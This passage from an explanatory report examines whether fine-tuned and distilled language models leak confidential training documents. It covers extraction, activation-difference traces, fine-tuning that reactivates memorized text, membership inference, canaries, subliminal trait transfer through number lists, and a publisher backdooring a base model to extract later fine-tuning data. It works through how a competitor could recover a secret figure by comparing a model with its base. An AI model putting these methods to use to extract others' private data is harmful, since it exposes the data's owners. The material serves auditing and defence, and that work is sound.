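| AG News (4 categories) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews (2 categories) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The method recovered most of the lost accuracy on AG News and much less on the other two. It also worked on a 3-billion-weight Llama model trained on MSMARCO, a collection of web text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Selection lowered it from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 from the original data.

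The selected web documents taught the new model similar things, though they were hardly any closer to the originals in vocabulary or meaning than random documents were. A competitor could use such a set to copy some of the contractor's derived benefit, but the set would contain the supplier's sheet only if the sheet was already in the pool. When Morris and colleagues put real training documents into the pool, results improved as their share rose, and they conclude that an adversary may be able to locate true training data this way. If an old process sheet is unnoticed on a public server, the published weights could help someone pick it out.

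In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of score to estimate what proportion of the training data came from each of several sources. They create 15 intermediate models between the base and the fine-tuned one, score labelled samples from every source at each step, and average the results by source. They then convert the averages into an estimate using a small neural network trained on mixtures with known proportions.

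WARP's estimates of each source's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 points for GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is a modest improvement on guessing equal shares, which is off by 15.4 points. A simpler version without the trained network did worse on BERT than adding up the results of membership tests. WARP also needs labelled samples from the same sources as the training data. Huang and colleagues tested it only on small models and used the categories within a dataset as the sources.

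One method produces a list of substitutes for the original documents and the other produces a set of percentages. Neither returns the originals. The percentages could still be sensitive, because a rival with sample documents on seals, blades and coatings might learn how the contractor's work divides among those subjects.

### Traces of the subject

A recipient can learn the subject of the training data without any candidate documents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing text. They then turned these averages into words, either by finding the tokens they corresponded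 to or by adding them to the model's activations while it wrote.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on false facts about baking cakes, then ran it and the original model on web text unrelated to cooking. The average difference between the two models' activations, when decoded into tokens, gave words such as "culinary". When the researchers added that average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model put recipes into its answers to unrelated requests.

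The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent and had it work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, had trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with the activation results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

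These traces seem to come from narrow training. When every training document shares a subject, the model can lower its error by always favoring that subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended facts less well.

The contractor mixed in no other data, so its model is close to the worst case. A recipient who learns that the contractor trained the model on documents about turbine seals may know only what it would willingly advertise. But if some of the documents concern a secret programme, their subject may itself be the restricted information.

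### Text that reappears after further training

A recipient can also train the published weights further. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning brings out text that a model normally won't reproduce. They fine-tuned three commercial-scale models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested them on 81 copyrighted books kept out of the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of a book, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories brought out far less, which suggests that the real books had reactivated text stored during pre-training.

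Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check, because Meta published both the original model and the assistant it trained from it. The original model reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, but this rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the assistant training had hidden much of the text without removing it.

The percentages are less dramatic than they sound because they count every word in a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. In the tests on unrelated authors, average coverage was 48.5%, and about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The models also reproduced much more of popular books than of obscure ones. But some of the recall was unmistakable, with runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's outputs covering 68.9% of *Coraline*.

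Further training can instead make memorized text harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* reports that researchers could retrieve 54.9% of the extractable pre-training data from StarCoder2-15B before fine-tuning and 23.5% after it. Such a drop may mean that the new training overwrote the text or only made it harder to retrieve, and the Llama result is a reason not to assume that the text was overwritten. Wang and Asokan likewise found that a second round of fine-tuning did not erase what their models had memorized in the first.

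Text that seems unreachable when a model is released may become reachable later, when someone else trains the model for an unrelated purpose. Liu and colleagues studied well-known books, which models probably saw many times, so the effect could be weaker for a small private collection.

### What the contractor has published

Suppose the contractor used full fine-tuning, trained on the 2,000 documents for three passes, and named the base model on the download page. A competitor who knows nothing about the documents could probably learn their general subject within a day. Sampling from the model might then produce convincing process sheets with headings and procedures close to the real ones, though the figures may or may not be right.

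Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model can help recover figures from the restricted documents. Suppose the competitor asks both models for the curing temperature. The base model gives 180 °C a probability of 20%, because it is a common value, and gives 187 °C 0.4%. In the fine-tuned model these become 22% and 8%. 180 is still the more frequent answer, so someone with only the fine-tuned model would choose it. But the probability of 187 has risen by a factor of 20, while that of 180 has barely changed, which suggests that 187 came from the documents.

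These numbers are invented, and the studies above didn't test the recovery of single figures this way. But Savine used the same comparison on whole sentences, and it takes almost no compute. It could also mislead the competitor, because the model would become more likely to produce the temperatures for other seals in the collection too. The competitor would probably get a short list of values that appear somewhere in the documents, and a competent engineer could test them in a workshop.

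If the contractor had used a low-rank adapter, the competitor would probably recover less text. In either case, the contractor can't take back the file. Anyone who holds a partial copy of the sheets starts with a large advantage, and the supplier's former customers and the contractor's former staff may hold such copies. The publisher of the base model could also have an advantage. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a publisher can prepare a model in advance to extract the data that others later fine-tune it on.

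## What distillation passes from one model to another

The contractor could keep its fine-tuned model private and publish only a student trained on that model's outputs. Outsiders then couldn't subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, or sample from the model trained on the documents. They could learn only what reached the student through the teacher's outputs, and the amount depends partly on which outputs the student trains on.

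### Written answers and soft labels

In hard distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. For an answer of *n* tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{student}}(\hat{x}_t \mid \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{t-1})$$

where the hats mark tokens that the teacher wrote. This is the usual fine-tuning loss with a model as the author of the text. It requires only the answers, so anyone with hosted access can do it.

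Soft distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary, not just the token it picks. These probabilities are called soft labels. At each position, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \tau^2\sum_{i} P_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(i)}{P_{\text{student}}(i)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. Before comparing the two models, the developer raises each model's probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one, so a higher τ makes unlikely tokens count for more.

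Suppose again that the contractor's model gives 180 °C a probability of 22% and the secret 187 °C a probability of 8%. If the student trains on written answers, 187 appears in about one answer in twelve, whereas soft labels include its 8% every time the question comes up, whichever figure the teacher writes. With τ = 2, the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 2.75 to about 1.7.

Soft labels are also harder to review. A contractor could delete every answer containing "187" from the student's training set. But an answer that says "180" would stay, and its soft label would still give 187 a probability of 8%.

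### How much memorized text a student inherits

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages. They then trained two models with 1.4 billion weights each on the same passages, a student with the teacher's soft labels and a baseline without them. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

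The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, the student reproduced 18, or 0.9%. Almost everything else the student memorized was simple, repetitive text that the baseline had memorized too.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function. Ordinary training rewards only the exact next token, which pushes a small model to assign high probability to text it can't otherwise predict. With soft labels, a student that can't match the teacher's confidence can spread its probability over several tokens.

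The student in this experiment trained on the original passages, which the contractor's student would not do. In a second experiment, closer to the contractor's case, the teacher continued the first 50 tokens of each passage, and a new student trained on the results. It also memorized 0.07% of the passages, but 50 of these were ones that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, nearly three times as many as with soft labels. This student's training data contained an original continuation only when the teacher had reproduced it, so those 50 passages had passed from the original data into the teacher's weights and then, through the teacher's output, into the student's.

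An earlier study of machine translation, *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), found that students memorized more than baselines of the same size. The teachers trained on between 12 million and 48 million sentence pairs. The students trained on the teachers' translations of the same sentences, and the baselines trained on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly than the baselines did. They also had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorization, in which a model produces the full translation after reading no more than three quarters of the sentence. One student correctly translated the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" before reaching the word for "football".

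The two studies differ in how much original text reached the student:

| Experiment | Original text in the student's training material | Student compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues, soft labels | All of it | Memorized less than half as much |
| Borkar and colleagues, written answers | The first 50 tokens of each passage, plus whatever the teacher reproduced | Memorized less than half as much |
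| Dankers and Raunak, written answers | Every source sentence and 18.4% of the original translations | Memorized more |

The difference in tasks probably explains some of the conflict. The teachers that translated often reproduced the original translation, because a source sentence has few reasonable ones. The teacher that continued web pages rarely reproduced 50 tokens of the real text, because the opening of a page can continue in many ways. The teachers' translations may also have been more uniform than the human ones, and so easier for a small model to learn, though Dankers and Raunak didn't test whether this caused the extra memorization. The choice between soft labels and written answers can't explain the conflict, because Borkar and colleagues' students memorized less than the baseline with both.

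In both studies the student memorized less than its teacher. Dankers and Raunak also found that students reproduced very few of the translations the teacher was least confident about. Students also did not reproduce unusually many of the sentences with high counterfactual memorization, which a model gets right only if they were in its training data. A supplier's one-off figure would probably also have high counterfactual memorization.

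A question about a curing temperature has one short right answer, which makes it more like a sentence to translate than the opening of a web page. The translation result may therefore be the better guide to which short facts the contractor's student model would learn.

### Facts missing from the student's data

Soft labels can also carry facts about examples that the student never saw. The main experiment in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) used data with no patterns, so a model could get the answers right only by memorizing them. When the teacher is a simple linear model, algebra explains the leak. Suppose the teacher multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. If it outputs 5 for the inputs (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), the weights must be 3 and 2. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the teacher's output for every other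 input, including the ones it memorized.

Behrens and Zdeborová tested distillation with 1,600 weights. Once the teacher had memorized about 2,000 random examples, a student trained on its exact outputs for 80% of them classified the other 20% with at least 99% accuracy.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorize 6,000 random strings of numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. Students trained on soft labels for some of the strings, and the researchers tested them on the rest:

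| Share of strings the student saw | Accuracy on the other strings |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time.

Behrens and Zdeborová measured something different from Borkar and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Borkar and colleagues' students inherited little, and raising τ reduced memorization, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová found that setting τ too low destroyed the leak. Reproducing a passage requires high confidence in 50 tokens in a row, and the flatter soft labels produced by a higher τ make that harder to reach. A student choosing a label only needs to score the right one slightly above the others, and flatter soft labels give it more information about how the teacher ranks them. The GPT-2 student also had the same architecture as its teacher and used τ = 20, while Borkar and colleagues' student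 had about a ninth as many weights as its teacher and used τ = 2.

Another test by Borkar and colleagues suggests that the effect is weak for ordinary text. They removed from the distillation data the 706 passages that the student had memorized, then trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorized only four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher had trained on the removed passages, but its soft labels for the remaining text apparently didn't pass them on.

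Behrens and Zdeborová used only synthetic data, and a language model with billions of weights is much harder to reconstruct from its outputs than a model with 1,600. But their result shows that a contractor can't assume a secret is safe just because the sheet containing it was missing from the distillation data. Removing the smallest probabilities from the soft labels made the students less accurate on unseen examples, so a service that reveals only the few most likely tokens may leak less.

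### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. In the usual experiment, the researchers instruct the teacher that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and filter out any output that contains anything but numbers. The student starts from the same base model and trains on the lists without the instruction. After training, it is more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

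*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers traced subliminal learning to the few points where teachers with different traits would choose different digits. Those digits look as random as the others to a human reader, but hiding them during training eliminated the effect.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained a Qwen model with low-rank adapters on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the most effective adapter rank, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. But this happened only when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, which identified the model as Qwen. With no instruction, the figure was 13%. The effect also disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in Pythia-160M,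 a small model with no chat training. Training the student for longer could strengthen the trait but made the student worse at modelling language in general.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, produced a stronger effect. They added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the teacher's activations while it wrote, instead of giving it an instruction. They had trained the vector to make the teacher produce a chosen phrase. This method passed traits to students in all four model families they tested, while the ordinary method had worked in only one. It also worked under full fine-tuning. Students became more likely to produce whole false statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", though the probability stayed low.

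A trait is a general tendency that affects many answers. Each of these experiments passed on a single word or phrase that the researchers had chosen in advance, and none passed on a document. The contractor's collection contains thousands of figures, and there is no evidence that a list of random numbers could carry them all. A dishonest contractor might have more success with a single short secret, such as the curing temperature. The contractor could steer the teacher toward that temperature, send the resulting number lists to a partner, and have the partner train a copy of the same base model on them.

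The same precision could help an investigator. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the base model and trained a new vector on the number lists alone. The new vector was close to the original steering vector, and when they added it to the model, the model's answers revealed the hidden preference.

### Benefit without the data

A student can also gain from data that its developer never had. *Data Laundering* (2024) demonstrated this with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A teacher first learned the answers to a test, and a student then trained on the teacher's outputs for a different set of questions. The student's test score rose, although the test itself was never in its training data. The effect persisted even with artificial questions that had no meaningful content. The higher score doesn't prove that the student was any better at the underlying subject.

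Later experiments support parts of this result. Behrens and Zdeborová's work on soft labels shows how a student model can learn answers to questions it never saw. Barbero and colleagues found a more useful benefit in mathematics. They trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems, then prompted it to generate new ones and kept 57,000 of those. A fresh copy of the base model, trained only on the generated problems, did about as well as the first model on four mathematics benchmarks. They conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's training data.

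### The 2026 allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The prompts focused mainly on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

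TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of publication. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

By September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company had counted seven Chinese developers and given figures for five:

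| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, including StepFun, and said the campaigns had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. A ministry spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese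 companies.

Most of the evidence is Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. The counts measure requests, not how much of Claude's ability ended up in another model. Trade-secret law determines whether such distillation is misappropriation, while export-control law determines whether the risk of it makes hosted access an export.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and used the responses as training data. It says one conversation contained the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme, and another included working passwords for a Russian government database. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. If these accounts are right, an engineer who pastes a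 confidential process sheet into a chatbot may be supplying training data to a company unknown to both the engineer and the sheet's owner. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone has recovered such material from the models trained on it.

Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, someone reading the exchanges could easily miss this kind of derived benefit.

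### The contractor's student

Whether the curing temperature reaches the contractor's student depends first on how the teacher generates its answers. If the teacher always outputs the most likely token, it gives 180 °C every time, and a student trained only on those answers learns nothing about 187 °C. If the teacher samples tokens according to their probabilities, 187 appears in about 8% of the answers. With only five answers about the seal in the training set, 187 has a 34% chance of appearing at least once. With a thousand, it appears about 80 times. A competitor could then compare the student with its base model, much as they could compare the teacher with its own.

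The figures most likely to survive distillation are those the teacher already gets right in most of its answers, which are also the figures that make the model useful. A contractor that wants a reliable assistant will keep training the model until it gives engineers the correct temperature, and after that almost any set of answers about the seal will include it. Long passages are much less likely to survive word for word, unless they are simple and repetitive, like the documents' standard header.

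What passes to the second model also depends on the prompts. As with extraction, prompting with the openings of the process sheets will probably draw out more of the original text than asking general questions about turbines. But engineers' real questions are also risky, because engineers ask for exactly the figures the supplier wants to protect.

Evidence of a figure's origin gets weaker at each step. The supplier's sheet has a document number and a confidentiality notice. The teacher's answer gives the temperature without either. The student's developer may mix that answer with a million others, describe the collection as synthetic data and delete it after training. A third company that bought the answers from a reseller may not know that the contractor's model wrote them. If the supplier later gets 187 °C out of the student, it has to show that the figure came from its sheet and not from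 a public source or a lucky guess, and it may not have access to the teacher or the teacher's answers.

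## Testing whether a document was used in training

The supplier has its own process sheet and wants to know only whether the contractor trained a model on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) introduced membership inference, which can sometimes determine this.

### Scoring a document

The simplest test measures the model's average loss on the document. A model usually predicts a text better after training on it, so the tester counts a low loss as evidence of training. This test is often wrong because every model predicts formulaic text well, even without training on it, while a table of part numbers may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

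Reference models correct for this. The tester trains them in the same way as the target model, some with the document and some without it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, measures the document's loss in every reference model. It fits one bell curve to the losses from models trained with the document and another to the losses from models trained without it. If *f* is the document's loss in the target model, its score is

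$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f)}{p_{\text{out}}(f)}$$

where the top and bottom are the heights of the "with" and "without" curves at *f*.

Suppose the sheet's loss averages 2.1 bits per token in models trained with it and 2.4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the contractor's model is 2.1, the score is about 90, which is strong evidence of training. But if training on the sheet lowers the average only to 2.39, a loss of 2.39 gives a score of 1.005, and the test can't usefully distinguish the two groups.

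### Error rates

The tester sets a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so testers usually choose a false-positive rate first, such as 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate at the corresponding threshold.

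Average accuracy is a poor guide to a test's value as evidence. Suppose one test flags 5% of training documents and 0.1% of others. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but a flag multiplies the odds that a document was used in training by 50. A second test that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of document is more accurate, but it wrongly flags 40% of the documents the developer never used, so a flag multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

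Many studies, like Savine, report the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a training document outscores an unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones too loose to support an accusation.

### Pre-training data

LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. For each experiment, they took a fixed pool of up to 100 million web documents and trained each model on a random half of it, so the training documents and the unseen ones came from the same source. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models, and doubling that number hardly helped.

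When the models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Training on the same text repeatedly made detection easier. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

Even the highest scores were unreliable. Of the 1,000 documents that scored highest on a 140-million-weight model after one pass through its training data, 713 were in that data. Choosing 1,000 documents at random would have found about 500 that were.

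*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using 18 attacks that require less compute. The best attack averaged an AUC of 0.68 across all stages of training. It is one of the oldest, and compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks that text. On pre-training data alone, none of the 15 attacks that work without labelled examples averaged an AUC above 0.61.

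The more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on maths problems written specially for training and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't explain the gap, since one of the maths sets was easier to detect than web pages that appeared several times as often in the training data. Nobody has shown that process sheets would be as easy to detect as the maths problems, though they are also uniform and written for a purpose.

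### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuned models are much easier to test, because repeated training passes over a small collection expose both its text and whether a given document was in it. The public base model can serve as the reference, as it did for Savine.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Training changes the probabilities at these tokens most, often making the right token more likely but still not the top choice, as with the invented 187 °C. Their score is the sum of the increases in log-probability at these tokens divided by the sum of the decreases.

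They fine-tuned three models on news text and compared 10,000 training passages with 10,000 unseen ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test found these shares of the training passages:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 98.1% | 4.3% |

For the contractor, the choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter would probably matter a lot, although Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter setting. The kind of text matters too. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports tests of a method on one small Llama model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method found 52% of the news articles in the fine-tuning data but only 17% of the healthcare records.

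### What a positive result means

Suppose the contractor used an adapter, and the supplier's test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The supplier runs it on an archive of 100,000 documents, of which the contractor trained on 1%. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 documents that the contractor used and 99 of the 99,000 that it didn't. The chance that a flagged document was in the training data is therefore

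$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 34\%$$

The same flag justifies much more confidence if the supplier already has grounds for suspicion. If the supplier had put the chance at 50% because of an email or a former employee's account, a flag would raise it to 98%.

Both figures assume that the false-positive rate really is 0.1%. If it is 1%, the 34% falls to about 5%.

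### Comparisons that mislead

Measuring a false-positive rate, like measuring an extraction rate, requires a matched comparison with text that the model never saw. Many researchers have used text written after the model's training ended for this. The WikiMIA benchmark compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A person could sort many of those passages by the events they mention, without consulting a model. Four of the eight earlier benchmarks that Shi and colleagues review split their data by date.

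Shi and colleagues instead matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They then checked that a classifier given only the words in each text could not distinguish the groups. Without this matching, the AUC of individual attacks changed by as much as 0.42. Some scores rose and others fell, so a mismatched comparison has no simple correction.

Comparing the supplier's older and newer sheets could have the same flaw. If the supplier changed its template in between, the test might only be detecting the template.

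### Whether a test can prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better-matched comparison documents can't fully solve the problem. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that this developer's model would have looked equally suspicious if it had trained on everything except this document. Measuring this would mean retraining the model many times without the document, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and usually couldn't afford the training. Testing the existing model on other documents doesn't measure this rate, because the model may happen to behave oddly on this document alone.

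An author can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the published version of a document and to unpublished drafts that no developer could have seen. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test can mislead, because publishing a document also changes other text in the training data. In their imaginary example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages use that name.

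A confidential process sheet is rarely repeated on the public web, but the contractor's own reports and emails may repeat it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag unseen examples that resemble a training example. They conclude that such tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples but can't reliably identify which of them the developer used. If the contractor trained on a test report that copied the supplier's figures, but not on the sheet itself, a membership inference test might wrongly flag the sheet, though the supplier's information would still have gone into the model.

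### Planted strings

An owner can control the false-positive rate by planting a canary, which is a random string, in a document before anyone else receives it. Suppose the supplier draws a reference number at random from 1,000 candidates, prints it on the sheet, and never uses the other 999. Later it measures the model's loss on the sheet with each of the 1,000 numbers and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If neither the sheet nor anything influenced by its number was in the training data, the ranking can't depend on which number the supplier drew, so the real number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

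More generally, if there are *N* candidates and the test counts any rank in the top *k* as a positive result, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The supplier doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else the contractor used. If it puts a different number in each customer's copy, it may also learn whose copy reached the model.

The bound doesn't cover the true-positive rate. A number the model was trained on only once may leave no detectable trace, a contractor may remove it while cleaning the data, and sheets delivered without a canary can't be tested this way. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary membership tests also weaken when the training text is reworded, even though the model keeps the knowledge. Some canaries are more robust to rewording.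 *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing, using canaries that influence a text's topics as well as its wording.

Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence, statistical watermarks in the text and long passages extracted word for word.

### Testing a whole collection

Evidence that is too weak for one document can add up over hundreds. If a test has an AUC of 0.6, and the scores of training documents and unused documents follow bell curves of the same width, training documents score about 0.36 standard deviations higher on average. That difference is almost no evidence about a single document. But if the scores are independent, a gap of that size between the averages of 500 training documents and 500 unused ones would be more than five times its standard error.

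Scores for sheets that share a template aren't independent. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, give tests that allow for this. They rank each suspect document against *n* documents known to be outside the training data and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known outsiders that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

A supplier with 99 unused sheets therefore cannot get a value below 1%, and it needs 999 to reach 0.1%. A second test compares the scores of the whole collection with those of documents known not to have been used in training. A third produces a list of suspect documents and keeps the expected share of false entries below a chosen level. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has the same aim.

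These guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that if the contractor did not use a sheet, swapping it with a comparison sheet would not change the statistical pattern of the scores. Niu and colleagues show that any departure from this adds directly to the bound on the error rate, so a departure of 5 percentage points would raise a 1% bound to 6%. Pooling documents also magnifies the problem with date-based comparisons, because a new template that shifted every score by 0.36 standard deviations would look just like training.

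The supplier can largely avoid this by creating the comparison set itself. It could write two equivalent versions of each sheet and toss a coin to decide which one to send. The unsent versions would be a fair comparison, as long as the contractor's other documents didn't repeat the wording of the sent ones. The supplier can't do this for sheets it has already delivered.

### Membership and content

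Morris and colleagues found with small models that a test can detect a passage that nobody can extract. Hayes and colleagues found the same when they checked whether each of the 713 training documents in their top 1,000 could be extracted from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest document to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A negative result, like a failed extraction, can be weak evidence that a document wasn't used in training. With the 5% test, a document that isn't flagged still has a 0.95% chance of having been used, down from 1%. A test that finds 98.1% of training documents, as in the full fine-tuning of Llama 2, is far more informative, and a negative result would lower a 50% chance to about 2%. Even then, the model could have been trained on a reworded copy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*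 (2026) points out that a paraphrased training document may keep its sensitive information while no longer matching the original text.

Membership can be sensitive even when it doesn't expose a supply relationship. One dataset that Shokri and colleagues tested contained hospital discharge records, so inclusion alone reveals that someone was a patient.

### Distilled students

Membership tests can also detect documents that a student model never saw. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies soft labels for them. The teacher sees a reference answer that the student doesn't. They tested whether the trained student could be used to identify which records the teacher had used.

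Ordinary loss tests found little, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56, because the student had never been trained to reproduce the reference answers. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write eight new answers for each record. They compared the probability the student gave each token with the highest probability given by any of eight reference models trained without that record. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the average AUC was 0.875. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found between 21% and 74% of the records. It also worked when the tester could see only the student's text, though less well. On one student, adapters weakened the test, and differentially private training, which limits what any membership test can detect, brought it close to chance.

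The tester in this study knew the full record, the teacher and the training settings, and had similar data for the reference models. A supplier investigating an unknown company's student might have only the sheet. The contractor's case also differs from the study because the contractor's teacher learned the documents in training instead of reading them while it supervised the student.

A positive result would still not show how the information reached the model. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counts everything the teacher trained on as training data for the student. By that definition, a positive test on the contractor's student could mean that the student's developer had the sheet, or only that it had answers from a model trained on the sheet. A canary might help distinguish these cases. Answers about turbine seals would rarely include the sheet's reference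 number, so a student that ranks the real number first is more likely to have trained on the sheet, or on a text that copied it, than only on a teacher's answers.

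## When courts and regulators treat weights as a copy of the data

Tests on a model produce probabilities, but a court has to decide yes or no whether the weights contain a document. The leading decisions so far concern songs, photographs and personal data, not secrets. Judges and regulators have relied on two legal tests: whether the file itself holds a copy (the storage test), and whether someone could get the content out of the file with reasonable means (the recovery test).

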